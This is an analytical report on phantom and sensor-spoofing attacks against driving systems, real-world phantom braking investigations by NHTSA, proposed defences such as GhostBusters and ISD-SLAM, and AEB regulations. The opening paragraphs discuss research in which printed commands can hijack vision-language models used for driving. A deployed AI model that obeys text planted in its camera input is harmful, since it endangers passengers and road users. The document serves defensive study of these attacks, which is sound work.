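GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models with no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues justify using them by stating that commercial autonomous vehicles allow their deployment, but they cite the documentation for a drone autopilot. They add that training a model for a specific task wouldn't by itself make it resistant to attacks. That usually takes training on examples of the attacks, which they leave to future work.

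Ling and colleagues write that the need for real-time responses currently limits the use of vision-language models in safety-critical control, and that the models serve mostly as auxiliary components. Ismail (2026) writes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that CHAI isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. Neither assessment comes from a manufacturer, and practice probably varies between brands. For example, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto announced in 2024 that its cars would run a vision-language model alongside their main driving network. Whether a printed command could influence such a car depends on how much control the vision-language model has over the driving, which none of the published tests covered here establish.

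The risk also depends on whether a company uses the language model in the car or only during development. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains a sign classifier using written descriptions such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop". Once trained, the classifier runs without a language model and can choose only from its fixed classes. It might still mistake a poster for a stop sign, but it couldn't follow a printed command such as "turn left".

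The detectors in the road-art tests were older than the attacks. Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet date from 2015 to 2017, and YOLOv5 from 2020. A car with radar or LiDAR could also check whether anything solid was there. The stereo results may be more relevant to current cars, because Subaru's EyeSight, which includes AEB, relies on a stereo camera. But the two commercial cameras tested are general-purpose products for robots and other machines, and Subaru's matching software may handle repeated patterns differently.

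## Unneeded braking and misread signs on public roads

Drivers in the United States have reported tens of thousands of cases in which a vehicle braked for no reason they could see. None is known to involve an attacker. The best records come from NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, whose defects office collects complaints from owners. An investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the office asks the manufacturer for its records. If the problem looks serious enough, the office moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

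| Vehicles and model years | Feature that braked | Vehicles covered | Reports | Crashes reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | Cruise control, alone or within Autopilot or FSD | 695,000 | 1,182 from owners to the agency; 25,900 with Tesla's records | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | AEB | Almost 3 million | 1,397 to the agency | 47 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
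| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 lorries, 2017–2022 | AEB | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis since October 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | AEB | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |
| Zoox test cars and robotaxis | Level 4 system | 258 | 4 | 4 | Recall in March 2025 |

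### Teslas that slowed on open roads

The Tesla investigation ran for more than four years. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint in which a car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The cars didn't stop completely or leave their lanes, and the agency identified no collisions.

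The braking happened only while adaptive cruise control was on, either by itself (level 1) or as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (level 2). NHTSA treats this braking as separate from AEB, which sounds an alarm and shows a warning in these cars when it intervenes. The alarm is useful evidence because drivers can't otherwise easily tell which system applied the brakes.

Slowdowns of this size caused no known crashes, which isn't surprising. If the driver behind made the same speed change 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars would shrink by 7 to 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 31 metres. Even if the Tesla lost the full 20 mph, only a driver less than about 0.4 seconds behind would hit it.

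The Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which most drivers in the simulator study of false braking failed to do. The owners may have done better because some had experienced the problem before, or because they could see a long stretch of empty road.

The cause is less clear. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which doesn't establish that removing the radar caused the braking. But the explanation is plausible if shadows were involved. They would have been accidental phantoms, since a shadow, like a projected pedestrian, is flat and gives no radar echo.

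Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. The number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. Better software probably explains much of the decline, though some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard" when it closed the case, but added that the closure did not rule out a defect.

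### Honda's emergency brakes

The Honda complaints concern AEB, which Honda calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System, so cruise control didn't need to be on.

NHTSA had 278 complaints and six reports of crashes when it opened the first Honda investigation in February 2022. By April 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints, which together with Honda's own records included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* gives 112 injuries, presumably because some incidents injured more than one person. By October 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the case nor obtained a recall.

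Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Honda and the owners may be describing the same events, because a system can work as its designers intended and still brake when there is no danger. Mobileye and the researchers who fooled its camera similarly disagreed about whether the camera had a flaw.

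The same dispute appears in the smaller investigation of the Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes three alleged crashes in those models, and two reports of injury. (Its table lists three incidents with injuries, so even the official count isn't quite settled.)

Honda has since won a class action over the braking system in older CR-Vs and Accords. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, the company argued that occasional problems don't make a braking system legally defective, and that its manuals warn of many limitations. That argument could succeed even if the cars braked unnecessarily, so the jury's verdict doesn't show that the owners' reports were wrong.

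### When emergency braking is the fault

No Tesla report in the investigation involved a crash, but 31 of the 1,294 Honda complaints (2.4%) did. This difference fits the fact that AEB can brake much harder than cruise control normally does, which gives a following driver less time to react. But the percentages don't measure how dangerous each system is. Tesla's records may include many mild events that an owner of another brand would never have reported.

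The typical false activation in heavy lorries is a poor guide to the harm reported. In NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the manufacturer, Daimler Trucks North America, states that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the lorry by 5 mph, which is less than the typical Tesla slowdown. Yet 24 of the 347 reports involve a crash and 13 involve an injury. One report is listed as a fatal incident, although the same table gives the number of deaths as zero. The crashes may come from the few activations that last longer, or from traffic following too closely.

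Daimler offered four AEB systems on the lorries under investigation: three versions of its Detroit Assurance and a product called OnGuard. The agency found similar failure rates for the three Detroit Assurance versions, but a significantly lower rate of claims for OnGuard on the same models and years. If the lorries travelled on similar roads, the difference is probably due to the braking systems. Something in the surroundings may still trigger each event, but OnGuard evidently reacts to it less often.

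### What manufacturers found when they looked

Hyundai's recall has the best-documented cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner complained, and it reproduced the braking twice in its own fleet that June. Its engineers then examined data sent by customers' cars and tested the camera software with the supplier.

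They found that the software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than a driver expected when other vehicles were close. The remedy is a software update that changes when the car brakes and how close it must be to the vehicle ahead. Four of the 376 reports describe a Hyundai being hit from behind, with four alleged injuries in total.

In these cases, the car was reacting to real objects, not phantoms. A driver may honestly report that the car braked for nothing when it had braked for a vehicle the driver considered harmless.

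Other recalls had different causes. Mazda recalled 35,390 cars from model years 2019 and 2020 because their AEB could falsely detect an obstacle and suddenly stop the car. vindecoder.site's *2019–2020 Mazda Mazda3 Recall* lists a software update as the remedy but doesn't identify what the system mistook for an obstacle. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,728 cars running one version of its software. According to *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake*, a communication error could cause false collision warnings or AEB. The fault was inside the car, so it could occur without a shadow, sign or projection. This AEB problem was separate from the cruise control complaints that led to the longer Tesla investigation.

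### Overhead signs, restaurant signs and the moon

The fault behind Nissan's February 2019 recall in Canada is closer to an accidental phantom. The recall covered 90,792 Qashqai and Rogue vehicles whose automatic emergency braking could react to a metal structure such as a railway crossing or an overhead sign. The car first gave a collision warning, and if the driver did nothing, it could slow suddenly or stop.

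The system mistook a real structure for an obstacle in the road. The error probably came from radar, because metal gives a strong echo and many car radars of that period measured height poorly. A sign above the road could therefore look much like a stationary vehicle on it. A camera might have corrected this mistake.

The best-known examples of misread signs come from drivers' videos, not from regulators. In 2020 Burger King built an advertising campaign around footage of a Tesla mistaking one of its restaurant signs for a stop sign. A year later, another driver filmed a Tesla whose display showed a low, yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. These cases show that the errors produced in tests with printed and projected signs also occur without an attacker, but a few popular videos aren't enough to estimate how often they occur.

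### Robotaxis that braked for the wrong reason

The clearest level 4 examples are two crashes in April 2024 described by Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Both involved converted test cars with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved from the car's left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

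In both crashes, the software braked for something real that posed no threat. In San Francisco, a wrong prediction caused hard braking, as in the false-vehicle example from Zhang and colleagues, and the safety driver didn't prevent the crash.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, partly to hard braking by the Zoox system. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist. Zoox updated the software in its test cars in July 2024 and in its driverless robotaxis that November, then filed a recall in March 2025. The company maintained that the problems were not defects and reported that they had not occurred in its driverless vehicles.

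A driverless vehicle that stops needlessly can also cause trouble for the people inside. According to Automotive Fleet, EasyMile, which operates autonomous shuttles, had to suspend its service over phantom braking.

### What complaints can and cannot establish

Complaints show that cars brake in real traffic without an apparent hazard, and that people believe this has caused some crashes. They also show patterns, such as the link between this braking and cruise control in Teslas, that a manufacturer can check against its own data.

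Reports of these events aren't enough to calculate a rate per mile. That would also require the distance driven with the feature active and the number of unreported events, which can be large. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many as owners had reported to the agency. Hyundai estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles, or about 4,200, had the defect, which is 11 times the number of reports it had received.

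Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints about Tesla rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Some of the increase probably came from owners reporting older events after learning that others had experienced the same thing.

Investigators need data from inside the vehicle as well as complaints. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, requests any stored record of the braking in each incident: the speed before and after, how long and how hard the car braked, and which system gave the command. It also asks what rate of false braking Honda allowed in its requirements, how the system handles false objects in its tracking, and whether other cars' radar signals could interfere with it.

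American Honda's reply might resolve much of the dispute, but few outsiders can read the incident data and braking records, which the company put in files marked as confidential business information.

Zoox gave the agency a list of hard-braking events, selected by measures such as the rate of deceleration, which let investigators look beyond reported crashes. One of the four collisions they identified fell outside the federal crash-reporting rules.

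### Whether anyone has attacked a car in traffic

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed phantom attack on a vehicle in ordinary traffic. The known attacks are tests by researchers, and none of the recalls or investigations described here attributes the braking to an attacker.

This absence suggests that such attacks aren't common enough to be obvious, but it doesn't rule out a few. The victim of a split-second phantom would probably report that the car braked and nothing was there, which is what most of the existing complaints describe. If one in 10,000 of the 25,900 Tesla incidents had been an attack, there would be two or three such cases, and investigators couldn't identify them from the complaints alone.

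The location of each incident, which the agency's letter asks Honda to provide, could help a little in identifying an attack. An attacker who used the same billboard every evening would produce a cluster of reports on one stretch of road, but so would an overhead sign that confuses radar. Investigators could return to the spot. If cars kept braking there, they would look for a harmless cause first, and if the braking had stopped, they might find nothing.

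Tape on a speed limit sign or stickers on the road remain until someone removes them. A projection disappears when the projector is switched off, and a hacked billboard goes back to its normal advertisement. People may never see a false object made with a laser, because LiDARs generally use infrared light.

The car's ordinary records may not help either. Crash recorders in American cars typically save a few seconds of speed, pedal and brake data when the car is suddenly jolted, so braking without an impact may leave no record. Even the more detailed braking data requested from Honda would look much the same whether the system had detected a real pedestrian or a projected one. A stored label such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" would show why the car braked, but not whether the pedestrian was real.

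Only the original sensor data could show whether a phantom attack caused a car to brake. A camera recording 30 frames a second would capture a phantom lasting 125 milliseconds in about four frames. Someone would have to save the video before the car overwrote it, suspect that the braking wasn't an ordinary fault, and examine the right fraction of a second. In a laser attack, the camera images might show only an empty road, so investigators would also need the LiDAR's point cloud.

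A robotaxi company is more likely to have this evidence, because it routinely records sensor data to develop its software. The owner of an ordinary car usually has to rely on a dashcam or whatever data the manufacturer kept. A brief attack is therefore hardest to prove at the lower automation levels, which include most cars.

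## Defences and the risk of ignoring a real object

Investigators may never find evidence of a brief phantom, so a defence has to work before the car brakes. Researchers have proposed several, from neural networks that recognise projections to road signs with digital signatures. Each can make the car disregard something its sensors have detected. If the object is real, the car will have ignored a stop sign or a pedestrian, which is usually worse than braking for nothing.

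### Four networks and a combiner

Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters to check whether the objects a camera's detector reports are real, using only the camera image. They compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and listed seven differences: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. They trained a separate small neural network for each of the last four.

- The context network receives the area around a sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
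- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and judges whether its surface is realistic. Bricks or leaves showing through suggest a projection.
- The light network receives the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture shifts between frames as the car moves.

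A fifth network, the combiner, takes the internal activations of these four and classifies the sign as real or phantom. The driving software can then decide whether to trust the detection. The researchers avoided a single large network because it would probably rely on the easiest clue, brightness, and fail on surfaces it hadn't seen. In 90% of samples, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others, so they seem to pick up different clues.

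The team collected images of real signs by driving around city streets at night with a dashcam, and images of phantoms by driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. These drives supplied 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. The team also trained the context network on pictures of roads without signs to teach it where a sign would be out of place.

GhostBusters had a true-positive rate of 0.994 with a false-positive rate of zero, while a single network trained on the same task had a true-positive rate of 0.976. A positive here is a phantom, so GhostBusters missed six phantoms in 1,000 and rejected no real signs. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms*, a patent on the same design, supports this reading because its combiner determines whether there is a phantom attack. The researchers also report that a few attacks still succeeded,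 which could not happen with zero false positives if real signs were the positive class.

The team tested GhostBusters with seven sign detectors, which phantoms had fooled between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. The success rate that remained with GhostBusters is unclear, because the team gives it as 0.01% in one place and as less than 1% on average in another. The second figure agrees with six misses in 1,000. The first is hard to explain, because a single missed phantom among 5,108 images would already be 0.02%. The team may have printed the fraction 0.01 (1%) as a percentage.

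The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 15 m/s travels two centimetres in that time. But the researchers processed signs in batches of 500, so this figure measures throughput rather than the delay for a single sign. The depth network also needs a second frame, which takes 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. The car travels half a metre in that time, which is still a short distance.

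An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could try to design a phantom that fools both it and the detector. The researchers simulated this with eight published methods, each with full access to the networks. On average, the committee's accuracy was more than 50% higher than that of any single network. The researchers also argue that an attacker controls only the projected pixels, and that smooth surfaces, which help to fool the surface network, are rarely found where a sign belongs. This argument is sensible for projectors but weaker for a digital billboard, which is smooth, bright by design and already beside the road. The phantoms in the training data were all projections, although the attack that stopped the Tesla used a screen.

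### What zero false positives can prove

A false-positive rate of zero sounds like proof that GhostBusters never rejects a real sign. How much it proves depends on the number of real signs in the test. If the true rejection rate is $r$, the chance of accepting $n$ independent real signs in a row is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

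$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true rejection rate for real signs could be as high as 0.06%. Some of the images showed phantoms, so the upper limit is higher. If half the images showed phantoms, it would be 0.12%.

The images aren't independent either. A dashcam films the same sign many times as the car approaches, and if the network classifies the sign as real in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If each real sign appeared in 20 test images, the 2,554 images would contain only about 128 signs, and the bound would rise to 2.3%. If the researchers split their data by image rather than by drive, the networks may also have trained on other frames of the signs in the test.

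The zero false-positive rate may also be misleading, because the researchers chose each detector's decision threshold to produce it. If they did this on the test images, the rate doesn't show how the detectors would perform on new ones, and the calculation above is too generous. A fair test would fix the threshold first and then measure the false-positive rate on new drives.

Those drives would also need to include daylight and real signs that a defence might mistake for phantoms. Many motorways display speed limits on electronic panels, which glow like a projection. The context network also might not expect a stop sign in the hands of a school crossing guard or a speed limit on the back of a roadworks lorry, both of which are there to protect people on foot.

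Phantoms are so rare that even a tiny rejection rate matters. Suppose one detected sign in a million is a phantom. With a rejection rate of 0.06%, GhostBusters would throw out about 600 real signs for every phantom it caught. To bring that down to one for one, the rate would have to be one in a million, and by the same rule a tester would need three million independent real signs, all accepted, to demonstrate it. (A car company with a large fleet could collect that many. A university team could not.)

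GhostBusters could still be useful if the driving software treated its output as one more piece of evidence. For example, the car could slow down gently for a suspicious stop sign while the camera captures more images. Letting GhostBusters veto a detection would require much better evidence that it works than researchers have published so far.

### Why depth helps with pedestrians more than signs

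Without radar or LiDAR, optical flow can distinguish an upright pedestrian from a picture projected flat onto the road, because the two change differently as the car approaches. Suppose the picture stretches from 20 to 60 metres ahead and looks like an upright figure to the camera. After the car has driven five metres, a real person who was 20 metres away would look a third larger from head to foot. The near end of the picture shifts by the same proportion, but the far end, now 55 metres away, shifts by only 9%.

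A real stop sign and a phantom sign on a billboard, however, are both flat pictures on solid surfaces, so LiDAR detects a solid object in each case, and both signs grow at the same rate as the car approaches. The depth network can still use the background, because a sign on a post shifts against the houses behind it, while a sign projected onto a wall moves with the wall. This cue is less reliable when a real sign is fixed to a wall or a phantom appears on a roadside screen mounted on posts.

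The group's project page gives an AUC of 0.99 for a version that examined only context, light and surface. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real sign. The version with the depth network scored just above 0.99, so depth may add little for signs. Depth could matter a great deal for pedestrians, but the published evaluation covers only road signs.

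### When two sensors have to agree

A designer could make a car ignore any pedestrian that only the camera detects. This would stop the car from reacting to nearly every projected pedestrian, but it would also make the car ignore a real one whenever the other sensor missed them. The risk depends on how often that happens.

Suppose the camera detects 98% of real pedestrians and the radar 90%, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that the camera always accepts a good projection as real, while the radar reports an object on an empty road 1% of the time. These invented figures show how much the rule matters.

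| Rule for accepting a pedestrian | Real pedestrians missed | Phantoms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 100% |
| Either sensor | 0.2% | 100% |
| Both sensors | 11.8% | 1% |

The strict rule, which requires the sensors to agree, blocks 99% of phantoms but misses almost six times as many real pedestrians as the camera alone. Out of 10,000 people in the car's path, it would miss an extra 980. Most of these misses would last only a moment because the car checks repeatedly. The dangerous misses are those that persist, such as when the radar can't separate a child from a parked car. Designers should let a car brake on weak evidence when the alternative is hitting someone, but requiring agreement makes the car wait for stronger evidence.

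A better version of the rule would check whether the other sensor should have detected the object. LiDAR gives a strong return from a person 15 metres away in clear weather, so a missing return there is strong evidence that no person is present. It is much weaker evidence in heavy rain or at 100 metres. This approach needs good estimates of what each sensor misses and when.

Requiring sensors to agree also fails if the attacker can fool the sensor used as the check. In a car where LiDAR can override the camera, a false wall made with a laser or a mirror passes the check because the LiDAR itself detects it.

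### Waiting for another look

A car that waits half a second before reacting will ignore a split-second phantom, such as a stop sign shown for a tenth of a second. It must also wait before storing the sign, because a system with spatial memorization may keep even a brief reading until the car has passed. Waiting doesn't stop attacks that use stickers, mirrors or a projection that stays on, and a tracker that fills in missing frames can help a flickering phantom stay detected long enough to trigger a reaction.

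A half-second delay hardly matters for a speed limit sign but can matter a great deal for a pedestrian. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², it stops with about six metres to spare. If it waits half a second, it travels 7.5 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her, discarding the record of her movement each time. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to guard against false alarms. The software identified the collision risk 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds to respond. At roughly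 40 mph, the car travelled about 18 metres during the delay.

The developers had included the delay because of ordinary false alarms. No phantom was involved, but a phantom defence would add the same kind of protection.

Besides making the car wait longer only for distant objects, a designer could have it brake lightly during the wait. An attacker could then always cause light braking, but would be less likely to cause hard braking. The car would also be less likely to hit a real pedestrian than if it waited without braking.

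### Maps and signed signs

A map of known signs could have exposed the false limit of 90 in the drone test. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues suggested that a navigation app such as Waze could collect the positions of signs from its users and share them with cars. They noted that such a database needs an internet connection for updates and that attackers could target it. False GPS signals, they added, could also make a car look up the wrong street.

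Maps are most often wrong where the road has changed. If a council installs a stop sign on Monday and the map isn't updated until Friday, a car that relies on the map will ignore a real sign for four days. Temporary limits at roadworks cause the same problem. A cautious designer might let the car accept any sign that lowers the speed limit, but accept one that raises it only if it matches the map. That would have blocked the false 90, but a false 30 on a fast road would still slow the car.

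*MobilBye* also proposed adding a QR code to each sign. The code would contain the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature that only the road authority could produce. The car would check the signature, then compare the coordinates with its own position. An attacker couldn't invent a valid sign, and a copy of a genuine one shown elsewhere would carry the wrong coordinates.

The researchers acknowledge that false GPS signals could defeat this defence too, by making the car calculate that it is where the copied sign belongs. A simpler attack might work at a junction, where a stop sign copied from the side road would be only a few metres from its proper position. GPS alone may not be precise enough to distinguish the two positions.

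Distance is another difficulty. A QR code with room for a short message and a signature might be 41 squares across. On a panel 30 centimetres wide, each square measures about 7 millimetres. If each pixel of the camera covers 0.02 degrees and the software needs two pixels per square, it can read the code only from about ten metres. At 15 m/s, the car covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so it would have to start slowing for the stop sign before the software could check whether the sign was genuine.

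The scheme also protects nobody until most signs have codes. Today a car would have to accept signs without codes, including phantoms, because rejecting them would mean ignoring every real sign.

*MobilBye* expressed optimism that signs and traffic lights would one day transmit their instructions by radio, which would make projections irrelevant. The same group's later project page says that communication between vehicles and their surroundings might limit the opportunities for phantom attacks but "won't eliminate them". The later view seems right, because a car would still need its camera to detect pedestrians, who don't carry transmitters.

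### Checking a LiDAR against the car's own motion

LiDAR phantoms need other defences. Besides random timing and pulse fingerprinting, researchers have tried to recognise false echoes by the shape of the returning light pulse. Nagata and colleagues consider this effective but point out that commercial LiDARs don't usually give access to the raw signal.

Their own defence, which they evaluated in 2026, uses sensors that a laser can't reach. Called ISD-SLAM, it protects a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Inertial sensors and wheel sensors measure how the vehicle turns and how fast it moves without looking at the surroundings. ISD-SLAM compares this with the motion calculated from the LiDAR, and combines the differences in direction and speed into one score:

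$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

The two $E$ terms are the differences, and the two $w$ terms are weights that the researchers tuned in simulation. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR's position and relies on the inertial estimate. Once the attack ends, it restarts the LiDAR calculation from the position it has reached.

Nagata and colleagues report that ISD-SLAM detects the errors caused by spoofing with over 90% accuracy. As with GhostBusters, the share of false alarms would matter more than the overall accuracy, because almost all real driving is free of attacks. But a false alarm does much less harm with ISD-SLAM, because the vehicle falls back on another estimate of its position and doesn't ignore anything in the road.

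The fallback can't last long. If the inertial estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled (an invented but plausible figure), it would be off by 0.29 metres after 29 metres, which a car at 15 m/s covers in under two seconds. That error could take the car out of its lane on an ordinary road. An attacker could also try to shift the estimated position slowly enough to stay below the threshold. ISD-SLAM also doesn't check for obstacles, so a false wall could still stop the car.

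The table compares the defences by what they are designed to do. Only GhostBusters and ISD-SLAM have test results behind their entries.

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Delay | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Projected signs | Perhaps signs on screens | About one frame | Electronic signs, signs in unusual places |
| Agreement between sensors | Flat pedestrians and vehicles | Signs on solid surfaces | Until the slower sensor responds | Pedestrians whom one sensor misses |
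| Consistency over time | Split-second phantoms | Stickers, mirrors, long projections | The waiting period | People who appear suddenly |
| Map of known signs | Signs that don't fit the street | Plausible signs, false GPS positions | Almost none | New and temporary signs |
| Signed signs | Signs without a valid signature | Copies used close to the original | Until the code is readable | Every sign without a code |
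| ISD-SLAM | Sudden errors in LiDAR position | False obstacles, perhaps slow drift | Until the error passes a threshold | Correct LiDAR positions |

Chen and colleagues simulated two backups, a driver and a separate emergency braking system. Neither reliably cancels braking that has already begun, so they can't replace these checks.

### What the rules test

Regulators in the United States and Europe require or will soon require AEB on new cars. Their rules include some protection against false braking, but none of the rules described here includes a test with a phantom object.

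NHTSA issued the US standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The standard also has two false-activation tests, both run at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking in either test. NHTSA described these tests as a baseline rather than a comprehensive check.

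Both tests use real objects that pose no danger. The steel plate mainly tests radar, because it gives a strong echo and lies flat on the road. A projected pedestrian gives a convincing picture but no echo, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for the projection.

The rest of the standard favours early braking. Stopping from 62 mph at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres, so the car must start treating a stationary vehicle ahead as real while it is still about that far away. Waiting half a second for confirmation would add 14 metres. The tests also use dummies and imitation cars, so a defence that rejected these as fakes would fail.

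Carmakers have opposed the standard since it appeared. NHTSA amended it in November 2024, but the changes concerned warning signals and the wording of other tests, not false activation. The industry's trade group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and its president said the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. The court has put the case on hold.

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The extension is still a proposal, although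 that article presents it as settled. Projections also look most convincing in low light, so carmakers who improve their detectors for real pedestrians at night may make those detectors more likely to respond to false ones.

UN Regulation 152, which took effect in 2020, covers AEB in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries. It requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, and to demonstrate this in a safety assessment that includes ordinary traffic scenes, such as turning in front of a waiting car. The driver must also be able to interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. As in the US standard, the false alarms the regulation covers come from real objects in harmless places.

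UN Regulation 157 makes a level 3 system responsible for responding to hazards. Its tests check whether the car avoids real or dummy road users, but not whether it ignores a picture of one. The regulation also requires a data recorder that logs the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, but does not require it to store the camera image that could expose a phantom.

Regulation 157 also requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and refers manufacturers to UN Regulation 155 for how to show this. In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type, test their protective measures, monitor for attacks and be able to analyse them afterwards.

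Whether a projected pedestrian counts as a cyberattack is debatable. Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably read this entry as covering a projector or laser, and must in any case consider other relevant risks. But the regulation lets the manufacturer choose the tests, and the results are rarely public.

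The United States has no binding equivalent. NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance comes closer to describing a phantom than any of the binding rules. In the guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, LiDAR and radar spoofing, and attacks that provoke false positives in machine learning. The guidance includes no method of testing for these attacks and no limit on how many real pedestrians a car may miss because of its defences against them.
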